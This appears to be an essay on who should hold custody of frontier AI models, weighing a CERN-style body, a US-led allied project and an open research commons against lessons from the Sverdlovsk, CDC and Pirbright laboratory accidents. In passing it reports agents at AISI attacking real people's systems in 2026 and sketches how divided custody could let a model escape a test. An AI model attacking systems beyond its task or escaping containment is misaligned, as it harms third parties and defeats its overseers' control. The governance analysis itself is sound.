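European governments founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for a university or a small country to build alone. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for an AI equivalent of CERN to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted the results shared with the whole world. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that frontier development may be easier to keep safe and secure inside one international institution than in many separate ones.

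CERN is an awkward model for a custodian. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Physicists can accept this because a paper about subatomic particles seldom helps anyone do harm. A frontier AI laboratory with the same publication rule would have to give away the methods, and perhaps the weights, it was supposed to guard. Without the rule, it would have to decide which member states' scientists could see them. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage makes a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, but leaving China out would leave the most dangerous rivalry in place.

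*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes a body that would build and share frontier models from one that would only research safety. It rates joint development as a "maybe" for making AI safe, and setting international standards as a "yes". A safety institute could follow CERN's practice of publishing much more easily, since most safety methods are harmless, but it would still need companies to let it study their models.

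### A US-led allied project

Belfield proposes instead that the United States, allied democracies and the leading AI and chip companies pool their money to build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The clusters would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them. The US government would most likely make the decisions, but allies and companies could object or withdraw. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter program, whose costs allied governments shared, and concedes that the program became notorious for overruns and delays.

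Belfield ranks three ways of building advanced AI on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resisting misuse. A purely national project comes first on security, and private companies come first only on feasibility, because they already exist. Belfield leaves out universities, thinking they could not afford the work. Belfield presents these judgments as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

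The main safety argument for the allied project is that its members control most of the supply of advanced chips. With a secure lead and no race among themselves, they could take more time to test a model. Secrecy would also be harder to abuse, because a leader who wanted to start a reckless training run would have to hide it from several governments and companies with staff on the project.

Governments can also impose stricter security than companies usually do. Belfield writes that the highest security levels would involve intrusive checks on employees' finances and private lives, limits on foreign travel, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. A company that imposed all this by itself would lose recruits to its competitors. But state security can fail too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret from most of the US Congress, yet the physicist Klaus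 Fuchs passed its findings to the Soviet Union.

There are serious objections to the project. It would begin as a pilot, and Belfield expects it to absorb the private and national projects only if it goes well, so at first it could be one more competitor. It would also concentrate enormous power in one government. An ally's main protection would be the right to leave, but the weights would stay in American data centers if it did. Countries outside the project might see it as a threat and respond with sabotage, blockades or a faster program of their own. Belfield hopes that including allies would calm these fears by making a surprise attack less likely, but China may not find America and its allies much more reassuring than America alone.

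Military use would be hard to avoid. Many of Belfield's comparisons are weapons programs, and a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a model that was good at cyberattacks would be under pressure to use it. Secrecy would make that decision harder to question. Belfield gives the example of the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when American officials overestimated Soviet forces partly because so few people could check the evidence.

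### An open research commons

Konwinski is more worried about concentrated power than about theft. He proposes a research commons that would give academic and other researchers frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models and the staff to support them. Scientists could then criticize the leading companies without having to join them. Konwinski admits the commons would never match the companies' budgets, but thinks scarcity might push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook.

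Konwinski does not say in his essay who would hold the commons' weights or who could halt a dangerous project. If the commons published its models, nobody could halt their use. If it kept some back, it would need guards, vetting and someone to refuse requests, and so would start to resemble the closed institutions he dislikes. The proposal is more convincing as a way to pay for independent testing of other people's models than as a plan for keeping dangerous ones.

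### Accidents in government laboratories

All three proposals assume that an institution without customers will take more care. Government laboratories that handle pathogens have no customers in the ordinary sense, and some have caused terrible accidents.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted over the districts downwind. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, report more than 100 deaths, although the scientists who traced the victims in the 1990s could confirm fewer than 70. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, a technician had removed a clogged air filter, and the next shift started the machinery without knowing the filter was missing. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris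 Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The laboratory was making a weapon that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to make, so admitting the accident meant admitting that the country had broken the treaty. A company can also hide an accident, but it cannot order the police and doctors to help. Manheim and Lewis point out that scientists, laboratories and the governments that fund them all have reasons to keep quiet even about accidents in lawful research, and they treat their list of 71 events as a lower bound.

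The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled a much smaller failure far more openly. In June 2014 scientists in one of its high-security laboratories tried a new method of killing anthrax bacteria. They saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the samples to laboratories with weaker protection. A week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. The CDC's own investigation found that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the work, and that a harmless strain would have worked as well. In July the agency published its findings, closed the laboratory and halted shipments from all its high-security laboratories.

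The CDC had shut down Texas A&M's work with dangerous pathogens seven years earlier, but writing and enforcing the rules did not protect it from a mistake much like the one at Texas Tech. However, it did stop its work, despite some damage to its reputation, and it told the public why. The Sverdlovsk and CDC laboratories were both public, so the difference between them is better explained by the press, courts and legislature around each.

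Ordinary accident rates do not favor public ownership either, since Canada's government public health laboratories report more exposure incidents per licence than its universities or companies. In AI, the clearest test so far is AISI. The institute had no products to sell, but its agents still attacked real people's systems in July 2026.

### Two laboratories and one drain

Joint projects add a different problem, as an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in England in 2007 shows. The disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs but does not endanger people. Only two laboratories in Britain had permission to work with the live virus, and they were neighbors at Pirbright in Surrey. One was the Institute for Animal Health, a public research institute, and the other belonged to Merial, a company that made vaccines. A public research council owned the site and leased it to the Institute,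 which sublet part of it to Merial.

The Institute's scientists used small amounts of virus, while Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 liters. Each laboratory disinfected its liquid waste and sent it down a drain. The drains joined underground and led to a plant, run by the Institute, that treated the waste with caustic soda to kill any remaining virus.

On August 2, 2007, sick cattle worried a vet at a farm about 4.5 kilometers from the site. Tests at Pirbright confirmed foot-and-mouth disease the next day, and the government banned the movement of livestock across Great Britain. By August 4 the Institute's scientists had identified the strain as one that nobody else in the country was known to hold. The government declared the outbreak over on September 8, but three days later a farmer reported another suspected case. The disease reached eight premises in all. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and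 Mouth Disease 2007*, puts the cost at £47 million for the environment department, Defra, and £100 million for the livestock industry.

Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, thought the drains were the most likely source of the outbreak. In July Merial had grown two batches of the outbreak strain, removed the cell debris, treated it with citric acid and flushed it away. Nobody had tested how well the acid worked on such thick waste. Merial's site director thought as much as a tenth of the virus might remain in the debris. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of it, a billion infectious units would have entered the drains. A cow needs to breathe in only about a dozen to have an even chance of infection.

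Some of the pipes were about 50 years old, and inspectors found misaligned joints, tree roots and a manhole that could overflow. Rain was exceptionally heavy around July 20, and builders were driving heavy vehicles over the ground above the pipes. Trucks then carried uncovered soil from the site along the lane that led to the first farm's cattle. Nobody proved that the virus travelled this way. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five points in its genetic sequence and from the Institute's at six, and the gap between the two counts was too small to show which laboratory it came from.

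### Who was responsible for the pipes

Most of the relevant facts were known to somebody. Merial's director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the drain, but the Institute's biological safety officer did not know this. The Institute, Merial, Defra and the research council had been writing to one another about replacing the pipes since 2003. They could not agree on the cost, the specification or how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and a plan to rebuild the site slowed them further.

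Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found Merial had met its duty to treat waste before passing it on. That duty assumed the pipe would contain any live virus that remained. Merial also had to follow strict manufacturing rules to keep live virus out of its vaccines, and its managers described those rules as the main influence on how they worked. A contaminated vaccine would have ruined the company's reputation with its customers, but a leaking drain did not contaminate the vaccine, and the nearby farmers were not customers.

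Public ownership did not ensure adequate care. Spratt found the Institute's laboratories well below the standard expected and blamed inadequate funding. A public laboratory is free of the pressure to win sales, but it also lacks sales revenue to pay for repairs to its pipes, and must persuade a government to fund work that nobody will notice.

Defra was supposed to supervise both laboratories, but it was also the Institute's largest source of money and relied on it to diagnose animal diseases. Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, found that this was a conflict of interest. Defra's only real sanction was to withdraw a licence, which would have closed a laboratory the country needed, so it issued shorter licences instead. According to the *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, less than half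 of one official's time was spent supervising all the animal laboratories at the highest containment level. The official knew that live virus probably reached the drains but trusted the treatment plant to deal with it. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator would at least have checked that the drains worked. Defra told the committee that it did not accept that regulation had caused the escape, but the Health and Safety Executive took over inspections in April 2008.

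Communication between the two laboratories remained poor after the outbreak. In November 2007, less than three weeks after the government renewed Merial's licence, a faulty valve again let live virus into the drains, which had been repaired and contained it. The Institute told Anderson that it had not known Merial was producing vaccine again, although the licence required the two to share such information. Years later, under its present name, The Pirbright Institute pleaded guilty to breaching its own licence and paid a £22,000 fine, though no virus escaped in those breaches.

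### Dividing custody of an AI model

A joint AI project could easily repeat this pattern. Suppose a company trains a model, a government runs the data center and a university tests the model for dangerous abilities. The university may switch off the safeguards because it trusts the data center's isolation, while the government assumes the model still has them. The model could then get out even if each partner followed its own rules. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026, when a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left a test connected to the internet.

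Callaghan thought a shared site needed a "controlling mind", a person or body responsible for the safety of the whole. A joint project could have one and still keep its main attraction, which is that no partner can act alone. One body could be responsible for security, with its own budget for repairs and a right to know everything the others do with the model, while every partner kept the power to block a training run. Belfield describes a technical way to enforce that power, in which the chips would start work only after every party had approved the run with a cryptographic signature.

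Belfield's allied project would not give its members that veto, because Belfield expects the United States to insist on making the final decision. The US government would then pay for much of the project, guard it, decide what it did and probably regulate it, which would give it a greater conflict of interest than Defra had. Belfield also proposes an international agency to check that countries develop frontier AI safely, which could act as the independent regulator Pirbright lacked. But the agency's main sanction would be to cut off a country's supply of advanced chips, which would be a weak threat against the United States because US companies design most of them.
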